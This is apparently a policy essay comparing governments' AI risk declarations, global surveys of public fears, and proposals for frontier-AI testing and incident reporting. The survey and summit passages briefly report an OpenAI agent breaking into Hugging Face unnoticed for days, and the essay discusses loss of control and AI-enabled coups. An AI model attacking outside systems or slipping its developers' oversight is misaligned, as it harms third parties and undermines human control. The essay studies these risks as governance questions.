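Governments have recognized unequal capacity several times. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, they said that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power. The 2025 Paris summit statement, which China and India signed, listed avoiding market concentration among its priorities. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned the same year that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

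Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the September 2026 statements from Washington and Beijing mention coups. The UN panel warns about authoritarian capture, but its warning is not an agreement between states.

Governments have, however, at least partly recognised the risk and committed to addressing it. The Council of Europe's AI treaty of 2024 requires members to have measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. That would include a president using AI to shut down parliament. But the treaty does not describe a small group seizing power or mention hidden loyalties, and it leaves out national defence, where a military coup would begin.

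Joint texts address gradual disempowerment even less. The closest is perhaps UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, in which governments agreed that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility and that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to it. These provisions concern individual decisions, not people's slow loss of influence across a whole society.

### Why coups get so little attention

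Governments were silent early on largely because the argument was new. They wrote the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul statements and the Global Digital Compact before Davidson and Kulveit published their papers. Much of the later work comes from a small circle of researchers, so many diplomats may not have seen it.

The lack of an agreed measure is a weaker explanation. Nobody can say how close a country is to an AI-enabled coup, but governments recognized loss of control as a risk in 2023 even though nobody could measure that either. Measurement matters more for verification than for recognizing a risk.

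The United States might resist language about sharing computing power because leading countries want to stay ahead. That motive explains less about how states treat the risk of coups, since requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders would not threaten a country's lead. Countries with no lead to protect have also focused on access rather than coups.

Non-interference is a more serious obstacle. Governments usually regard how a country chooses its rulers as its own business, and China is especially firm about this. But the African Union suspends members after coups, and its 2007 charter on democracy prohibits leaders from refusing to leave office after losing an election.

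The African example supports another explanation, that governments are reluctant to make rules that would bind themselves. The African Union has been much quicker to punish soldiers who overthrow presidents than presidents who change the constitution to stay in power. Leaders may similarly welcome a rule against disloyal AI companies but not one that limits their own control of military AI. This reluctance and the principle of non-interference are probably the main obstacles from now on, though there is little direct evidence of what happened in the AI negotiations.

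The explanations lead to different expectations if a government formally proposes the subject.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The argument is new | Governments accept the wording without much dispute once experts have briefed them |
| No agreed measure | Governments accept it after researchers develop reliable tests for hidden loyalties |
| Leading countries want to stay ahead | The United States and China object, while countries without frontier laboratories support it |
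| Non-interference | Governments reject it at the UN but adopt similar rules at home or in regional treaties |
| Governments are suspects | Leaders accept limits on companies but reject the same limits on heads of state, even at home |

Negotiating drafts that show who added or removed each sentence would be the best evidence of why coups were left out. If no government proposed a sentence about coups, the more likely reason is that the issue was new or that governments weren't interested. If some governments proposed one and others deleted it, the most useful test would be whether those that deleted it also refused to require their own military AI to disobey illegal orders.

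## What people in different countries fear most

Most international surveys about AI cover lost jobs, hacking and false information. Only a few cover weapons or loss of control, and pollsters seldom ask about AI-enabled coups. The results can still show whether people share their governments' priorities. But a country's general mood about AI is a poor guide to which dangers its people fear most, because someone excited about AI may still fear losing a job to it.

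### Anxious countries and calm ones

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) compares 25 countries, excluding China, by whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The medians across the 25 countries were 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally concerned and excited, IT-Online reported. When Pew asked Americans again in June 2026, 52% were mainly concerned, up from 37% in 2021, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI*.

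Other pollsters found much the same pattern. In Ipsos' 2026 AI Monitor, which surveyed 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also relatively nervous, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford University figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*.

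The poll with the widest coverage, the World Risk Poll, is now largely out of date because it was conducted in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. It covered 125,000 people in 121 countries. 39% expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, and 28% expected it mostly to harm them, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*.

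Only 19% of Indians told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI, but in a larger survey about particular risks, at least two thirds of respondents in every country, including India, were moderately or highly concerned. These answers are compatible, because a person can worry about several harms and still be just as excited about the benefits. The samples also differ, since Pew interviews Indians in person, while the larger survey used online panels, which miss many poor and rural people.

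### One list of risks in seven countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger survey, which the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG. More than 48,000 people in 47 countries took part between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). They rated how concerned they were about 13 "potential negative outcomes" of AI, and anyone who answered "to a moderate extent" or more counted as concerned.

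Worldwide, 85% of respondents were concerned about cybersecurity, 83% about losing human contact, 82% about misinformation, 82% about loss of privacy or intellectual property (a single item in the survey), and 80% about job loss. Environmental damage and bias came last, at 69% and 68%.

The next table shows the top concern in seven countries, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and the share who thought existing safeguards were adequate.

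| Country | Top concern among the 13 | Benefits outweigh risks | Safeguards adequate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| China | Job loss, alone or tied | 69% | 69% |
| Nigeria | Job loss, alone or tied | 74% | 70% |
| South Africa | Job loss, alone or tied | 51% | 52% |
| India | Cybersecurity or loss of human contact | 55% | 73% |
| Brazil | Cybersecurity or loss of human contact | 44% | 54% |
| Germany | Cybersecurity or loss of human contact | 37% | 33% |
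| United States | Cybersecurity or loss of human contact | 35% | 29% |

People ranked the risks in a similar order whether overall concern in their country was high or low. Concern was lowest in China (67%) and highest in Greece (87%), but bias or environmental damage came last in both, as it did in every other country. The main difference was over jobs. Job loss came first or joint first in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the three countries in the table. These five include democracies and autocracies, so political systems do not explain the result. Local experience may explain more of it. About a third of South Africa's workforce is unemployed, and many Chinese people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

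The first seven risks are within five percentage points of each other worldwide, so their order is uncertain. With about 1,000 people surveyed per country, chance alone could move a national figure by two points in either direction. The bottom of the list is more reliable, since seven points separate environmental damage from the next risk, unequal access to AI.

People may also consider cyberattacks one of the worst dangers of AI but not one of the worst facing their country. For the Munich Security Index, people in 11 countries rate 32 risks of all kinds, partly by how much damage each would do. In the G7 group of rich democracies, cyberattacks, economic crises and disinformation are the leading concerns, according to Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026). In Brazil, India, China and South Africa combined, climate change came first and cyberattacks fell from fourth place to eighth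 in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference*.

The index has no question about whether an attacker would use AI. Its question on disinformation covers only "disinformation campaigns from enemies", so a Chinese or American respondent who distrusts their own government's propaganda cannot say so.

### Loss of control, weapons and extinction

Gillespie and colleagues did not ask about loss of control or weapons. The most recent evidence is a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, again without China, by the British research firm Public First. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control was among the most common fears about AI, along with job losses and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes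 control".

An earlier survey that the UK government published in 2023 asked about each danger separately. In nearly all the countries it covered, more than half of respondents were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI help with biological weapons and humans losing control of AI. The share who agreed that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

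Fewer people put such dangers first when they have to compare them with others. In an August 2025 survey of Western countries, AI came low on the list of likely causes of human extinction, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* also ranked harmful outcomes of AI low over the next two years, at 30th, while they ranked misinformation second and cyber insecurity sixth.

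Loss of control is therefore a common fear, as the official texts imply, but probably not most people's greatest one. Respondents may tell a pollster that they worry about a frightening possibility even if they have never thought about it before. Job loss is easier to imagine and may already have happened to a friend. In the Melbourne survey, 42% of respondents said they had personally experienced or observed job loss from AI.

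People also use "control" in a more everyday sense. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveys people about AI every two months and reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025). In a round on AI agents, participants welcomed the convenience but wanted human judgement and a way to undo mistakes, and nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, according to *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. They were mostly thinking of everyday mistakes, such as an assistant sending the wrong email, rather than an AI copying itself across foreign servers. That round had about 1,000 participants from some 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country, which is far too few to compare countries.

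Opinions may have changed since these surveys. Public First and Pew both finished their 2026 polls before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and the publicity could have made loss of control seem much more real. Views of AI had already shifted before then. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 72% to 55% in India and from 71% to 44% in Brazil between 2022 and 2024.

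### Surveillance and the Chinese students

Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024 for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* Of the AI risks they were asked about, surveillance worried the students most. Misinformation came second and existential risk third, ahead of inequality, political tension and bias. This is the best available evidence on whether the Chinese public shares its government's relatively relaxed view of surveillance, and it suggests that people don't, though the students are an unusual group.

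Of the same students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The students considered nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics more worrying than AI. About 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

Students at two elite universities are younger and much better educated than most Chinese people, and some will have been thinking only of tracking by companies. Corvino and Li also did not question American or European students, so the results don't show whether Chinese students worry more or less than they do. Still, the students' answers make it hard to argue that people in China do not mind surveillance. Respondents who fear the authorities would normally play down such a concern, so the true level may be higher.

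Elsewhere, people seem to want some surveillance. In the UK government's survey, respondents in every country counted detecting crime from camera footage among AI's most useful applications, alongside diagnosing illness. But a person can approve of cameras that catch burglars and still fear a government that reads private messages. The Melbourne survey cannot separate these views either, because its privacy item also covers intellectual property and does not mention the state.

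Censorship also affects what Chinese respondents hear before they are polled. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes policymakers and the public as highly optimistic.

Some of that optimism may be anxiety. Asterisk suggests that among people who lived through the layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from the outside. A worker who rushes to learn the latest AI tools may love them or be terrified of being left behind. This would help explain why Chinese respondents in the Melbourne survey were among the most positive about AI's benefits but still put job loss at the top of their fears.

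### What pollsters leave off the list

None of these surveys included a question about whether AI might let a small group seize a country. The closest items on the Melbourne list are unequal access to AI, which concerned 76% of respondents, and the undermining of human rights, which concerned 79%. Neither is a good substitute. For example, a ruler could give everyone access to AI and still use it to stage a coup.

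*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who each chose three risks from a list of 24 that worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so the experts had real preferences but were far from a consensus.

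The public might disagree with the experts if it saw the same list. But although power concentration gets little attention in public surveys, that is not evidence that people are indifferent to it.

### Do people agree with their governments?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people to choose between policies instead of rating their fears. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

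People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference, because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. The gaps over who should write the rules and at what level were only about a quarter as large as the 12-point gap.

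| Country | Aim | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, but weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
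| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |

German public opinion fits the EU's approach to AI well. Washington's approach is at odds with American opinion, since Trump opposes strict regulation while Americans prefer safety to innovation and government rules to self-regulation. The American and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI, but their publics feel very differently about the technology and also differ over policy.

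In China, people and government differ mainly over who should set the rules on AI. Beijing calls for the UN to write them, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Respondents also leaned towards safety, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Translation may have affected this result, because some respondents may have taken *anquan*, the Chinese word for "safety", to mean public order.

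Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Gillespie and colleagues found that at least 60% of people in every country, including China, supported international laws on AI. Their respondents could support both national and international rules, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between them. Chinese respondents may well accept an international agreement as long as it does not replace China's own rules.

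Lundgren and Tallberg found that people had a clearer preference for international rules on AI in warfare than in policing or the workplace. The United States and Russia nevertheless oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The survey question did not cover treaties or giving up weapons, so the answers are weak evidence that people would accept a ban that a rival might break.

Americans' views on disinformation are closer to Europeans' than to their own government's. Ipsos found that most Americans expect AI to make online disinformation worse, while the Trump administration has removed misinformation from its guidance on AI risks. Worldwide, 87% of people in the Melbourne survey wanted stronger laws and fact-checking against AI-generated misinformation. The survey did not ask who should decide what is false, so European regulators and Chinese censors could both cite that figure.

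Education and income may explain part of the gap between the public and governments. Respondents with degrees, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others, and officials who negotiate over AI mostly come from that group. The same respondents were no more supportive of international rules than anyone else. An American leader who put innovation ahead of safety would therefore be defying public opinion, but an American or Chinese leader who refused to sign an international agreement would not clearly be doing so.

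## Whether agreement shrinks as the list of catastrophes grows

Governments have signed several joint texts on AI since 2023. Comparing these texts is one way to find out whether states agree less when a text covers more dangers. There is good reason to expect this, because almost any government can oppose bioterrorism, but surveillance and power concentration raise questions about how governments treat their own people.

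### Nine texts and seven categories

The next table shows how nine official texts treat each category. "Grave" means the text names the risk among the worst, for example as catastrophic, severe or systemic. "Ordinary" means it names the risk as one harm among others. "Absent" means it omits the risk or covers it only with a general word such as "privacy" or "security".

Some marks depend on judgement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The same passage names problems of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, so all four count as grave. Privacy appears only in a long list of subjects to address, so mass surveillance counts as absent.

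The BRICS text is the statement on AI governance that the group's leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. BRICS includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Geneva row covers only the four areas where the co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue saw governments converging. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out those areas.

| Text | Loss of control | Weapons help | Cyberattack | Military AI | Surveillance | Disinformation | Power concentration |
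|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Grave | Grave | Grave | Absent | Absent | Grave | Absent |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Grave | Grave | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Paris, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Geneva co-chairs, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ordinary |
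| BRICS leaders, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Grave | Grave | Ordinary | Absent | Absent | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Grave | Grave | Grave | Absent | Absent | Grave | Ordinary |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Ordinary | Grave | Grave | Absent | Ordinary | Ordinary | Absent |

The narrow list consists of loss of control, help with weapons, and cyberattacks. Four of the nine texts name all three, and adding most of the disputed categories to the list lowers that number.

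| List | Texts that name every item | Which ones |
|---|---:|---|
| Narrow list | 4 | Bletchley, China, EU, US |
| Narrow list and disinformation | 4 | Bletchley, China, EU, US |
| Narrow list and power concentration | 2 | China, EU |
| Narrow list and surveillance | 1 | US |
| Narrow list and military AI | 0 | None |

The counts fit the expectation that agreement shrinks as the list grows, but less well than they seem to. Adding disinformation to the list doesn't reduce agreement, because the word is broad enough to cover different concerns. The EU's version is "harmful manipulation" of large numbers of people, China's includes threats to its ideology, and the American plan focuses mainly on fake evidence in court. The only mention of surveillance is an American complaint that Chinese companies are shaping international standards for it. Texts that mention power concentration are nearly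 always referring to unequal capacity, not coups.

Military AI scores zero mostly because governments discuss it elsewhere. It would score higher if the table included the texts on nuclear command or the summits on responsible military AI. The UN excluded the subject from the Global Dialogue. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the UN's approach as seeking consensus on some issues while avoiding others, and asks how that approach will treat technology with both civilian and military uses.

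Five of the nine texts are joint texts that governments endorsed. More surprisingly, only the oldest of these, from Bletchley, contains all three risks on the narrow list. The Seoul ministers left out cyberattack, and the Paris, New Delhi and BRICS texts name none of the three. China, the EU and the United States each wrote about these risks in their own texts in 2025, but governments had largely stopped including them in joint ones.

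### Who signed at each summit

| Summit | Endorsers | Notable refusals | Main subject of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among those present | Risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Severe risks, with innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61, including the African Union | United States, Britain | Inclusion, sustainability and open markets |
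| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91, including the EU and a UN agency | None among the leading AI powers | Access, skills and economic growth |

The agenda had always included more than catastrophe. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records that participants at Bletchley also discussed disrupted elections and global inequality. But in the declaration, governments reserved their strongest language for frontier models.

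China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement and gave no public reason. The statement was more specific than the Bletchley one and raised the prospect of risk thresholds. A narrow list was therefore not enough to get both China and the United States to sign. China may have objected to the thresholds or to joining a group made up mostly of American allies and partners, but there is little evidence for either explanation.

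The Paris summit had a wider agenda, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign its statement. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports 61 signatories for Paris. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, but the Americans gave no detailed objection to the text. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain was thus objecting partly to the absence of the narrow risks. A text that kept them and added inclusion might have won Britain's signature, but probably not that of the United States.

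India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). This time the United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed the declaration. The number of countries and global organisations endorsing it reached 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

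The text they endorsed commits them to very little. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), as published by India's embassy in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", which appears more than 15 times in the Bletchley Declaration. The New Delhi signatories repeatedly "take note of" new initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging something without approving it. On safety, they recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of industry-led voluntary measures.

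The available drafts don't establish that India deleted the risks to bring the Americans back. A revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) on 10 February, nine days before the summit's text was final, is almost identical to the published version. If anyone asked to remove risk language, they did so before then. India may simply have started with a text about development because it wanted to discuss that.

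The rise from 29 endorsers to 91 also owes much to who was invited. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, while India invited most of the world. It is fairer to compare the same 28 original countries across the summits. In Seoul, 25 of them signed, all except China, Brazil and Ireland. In New Delhi, 26 signed, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. The much weaker New Delhi text therefore gained one more signature from this group than the Seoul text did, although it regained China's, which matters more than most.

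Two important governments declined to sign a declaration with a wider agenda in Paris, but signed one in New Delhi that committed them to less. None of the summits directly tested whether agreement shrinks as the list of catastrophes grows, because the later texts replaced the Bletchley list with access, skills and growth instead of adding surveillance or coups to it. No summit declaration has yet covered both mass surveillance and loss of control, so nobody has seen which governments would refuse to sign one that did.

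### What came out of Geneva

The Global Dialogue brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It produced no document for states to sign. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The summary is their own account of the discussion, so it does not reach the level of recognition even where they report broad agreement.

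They saw governments converging on four points. AI can help development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits. Governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a useful place to meet. None of these points is about a catastrophe in the narrow sense, although safe and secure AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes.

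The third point also looks firmer in the summary than in the speeches. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compared the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on international human rights law. The joint statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did the statements by Japan and Türkiye. Japan's omission is a reason not to read this as a split between democracies and autocracies, and so is the position of Uruguay, which belongs to the Group of 77 but invoked human rights law in its own statement.

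EJIL: Talk! found that access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments. This matches what governments had asked for in the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received beforehand. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

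A forum open to everyone may produce this sort of result on any subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder, and that its members struggle to agree on more than the minimum all of them can accept. The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and its present mandate ends with that meeting.

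### Keeping the list short

People who want a short list argue that the United States and China will keep competing over chips and influence, so any agreement has to concern outcomes that would be disastrous for both. They add that every extra item gives some government another reason to refuse.

The GCSP article makes this case on behalf of the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that wants international rules confined to four "ultimate risks". It proposes tests before release, prompt reports of serious incidents and a common threshold for deciding which models need scrutiny. It argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow measures of this kind and grew from there.

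International agreements on new technologies have started both narrow and broad. The first US-Soviet nuclear agreements, such as the hotline and the partial test ban of 1963, were narrow. But in 1919, when commercial flying had barely begun, governments adopted a single convention that covered airspace, pilots' licences, airworthiness and an international commission. States can start broadly when the technology is young and few of them have much to lose.

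Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar line at a high-level UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed "narrow agreements that all countries can support", such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Chinese and Western scientists had already warned of the two dangers that Amodei emphasised. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that, after meeting in Venice in 2024, they said loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

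Others at the Security Council meeting wanted to add to the list. Yoshua Bengio named the concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning the gaps between attackers and their targets, between the leading companies and the public, and between the leading countries and all others. Amodei runs one of the leading companies and Delangue's business depends on open models, so each man's list suits his firm, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

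### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

The argument for a longer list is partly about fairness. The countries that hold the technology also decide which dangers deserve a summit, and they tend to choose dangers that other people might cause. AI already harms people, for example when police arrest someone because of a false face match or a scammer uses a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the UN's scientific panel found that many harms of AI fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged.

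Supporters of this view see the UN as the natural place for a broader discussion. Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity when countries are losing ways to cooperate. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains that many of the countries behind the Dialogue value the UN because it is the only platform where every state can take part, and because they hope to change unequal global structures. China appeals to the same hope. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference*, from the conference China held in July and published in Beijing Review (2026), calls for urgent action on "unfair distribution of power".

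A longer list can make agreement easier if the new item is something that reluctant countries want. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) suggests a comparable package for AI that combines tests of frontier models with fairer access.

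Here is how this could work, using invented numbers. Suppose ten states must all accept a text on testing frontier models. Five lead in AI, and each has a 95% chance of accepting. The other five are developing countries, and each has an 80% chance because it sees little benefit. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept is about 25%. Now add a promise of access to AI. Each leader's chance falls to 90% because it likes the text a little less, but each developing country's chance rises to 98%, so the chance that all ten accept rises to about 53%.

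If the negotiators instead add limits on domestic surveillance, and each state's chance of accepting falls to 70%, all ten accept only about 3% of the time. Governments can offer each other access, whereas limits on surveillance mainly benefit citizens, who take no part in the negotiations. This may be why governments that ask for a wider agenda usually mean access. The Shanghai statement, for instance, addresses unfairness between countries, not a government's power over its own people.

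New Delhi is the best evidence against relying on such packages. Developing countries got a text about access, but it did not require anyone to share anything and did not mention the gravest risks. A critic of the wide agenda could fairly say that it produced neither half of the bargain. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star* instead blames the countries most able to shape AI, which it considers the most reluctant to build shared institutions.

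### Different groups for different risks

Governments could also let different groups deal with different dangers instead of trying to agree on one list. They roughly do this already. The United States and China have a channel for incidents, the Geneva weapons talks have their own members, and the Council of Europe has a treaty on AI and human rights that China has not signed.

Separate groups are attractive because each needs only the countries that matter for its risk. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so those nine could settle how to keep AI away from launch decisions. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier training. A treaty on police cameras among 40 democracies would be worth having even if no autocracy joined. Separate groups would also stop a government from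 blocking progress on one risk because it objected to another.

Several people involved in the UN process favour some version of this. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), by Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes that small groups of countries test how their rules can work together and publish the results. The UN would still provide a common baseline, built from existing frameworks and international human rights law. In Geneva, governments discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect separate initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) compares this idea to the UN bodies for climate science, aviation and health. A participant at a Brookings discussion in July preferred to think of the UN as the conductor of an orchestra.

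However, some risks would end up with no group. No existing body has taken charge of AI-enabled coups, for example. Small countries would struggle to staff so many meetings, and some would have no say over frontier models that affect them. Separate talks also make trades harder, because a government cannot offer computing power in one negotiation in return for testing in another.

Coalitions can also divide countries into opposing camps. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI and economic opportunity at a Washington summit on technology supply chains. Three weeks later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two coalitions together would deepen the split between American and Chinese AI governance. Neither coalition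 formed around a particular risk, so both are examples of countries dividing by allegiance rather than by subject.

### The same danger, different remedies

Governments that agree on a short list of catastrophes may still disagree about what to do. For example, they may agree that the most powerful models need scrutiny but disagree about which models those are. One common measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The GCSP article reports that South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations, and suggests an international range from there to 10²⁷. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, a tenth of the Korean figure. By this measure, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

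The United States and the EU disagree more about testing. Under the American order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licences. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess them and can fine those that don't. A joint promise to "test frontier models before release" would suit both governments, because each could say it already does so. But it would change nothing until they decided whether a company may refuse and who may stop a release after a bad result.

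Everyone who addressed the Security Council on incidents wanted better reporting, but their proposals differed. Amodei suggested notifying states of incidents that matter for global security. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share information about emerging threats. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did. Such a record could help defenders everywhere, but others could also learn from it how to repeat a successful attack. Delangue also wanted open-source tools to spread more widely, whereas Anthropic had responded to the same danger by keeping its strongest hacking model from the public.

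Rules also need to define carefully when a reporting deadline starts. New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the GCSP article recommends a similar limit for everyone. OpenAI did not notice for days that its agent had attacked Hugging Face. If the 72 hours start when a developer discovers an incident, one with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. If they start when the incident begins, a developer can miss the deadline before it knows about the incident.

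Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would probably attract more signatures than any of these measures. Members of the 1972 convention have already promised not to make such weapons by any method, so they would give up almost nothing by signing. Amodei also asked for a way to evaluate models and verify that states keep their promises. At the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* in Geneva, António Guterres called for verification of frontier systems. Verification could make the ban much more useful, but governments would have to decide who may examine an American or Chinese model, and what happens to a model whose parameters anyone can already download.
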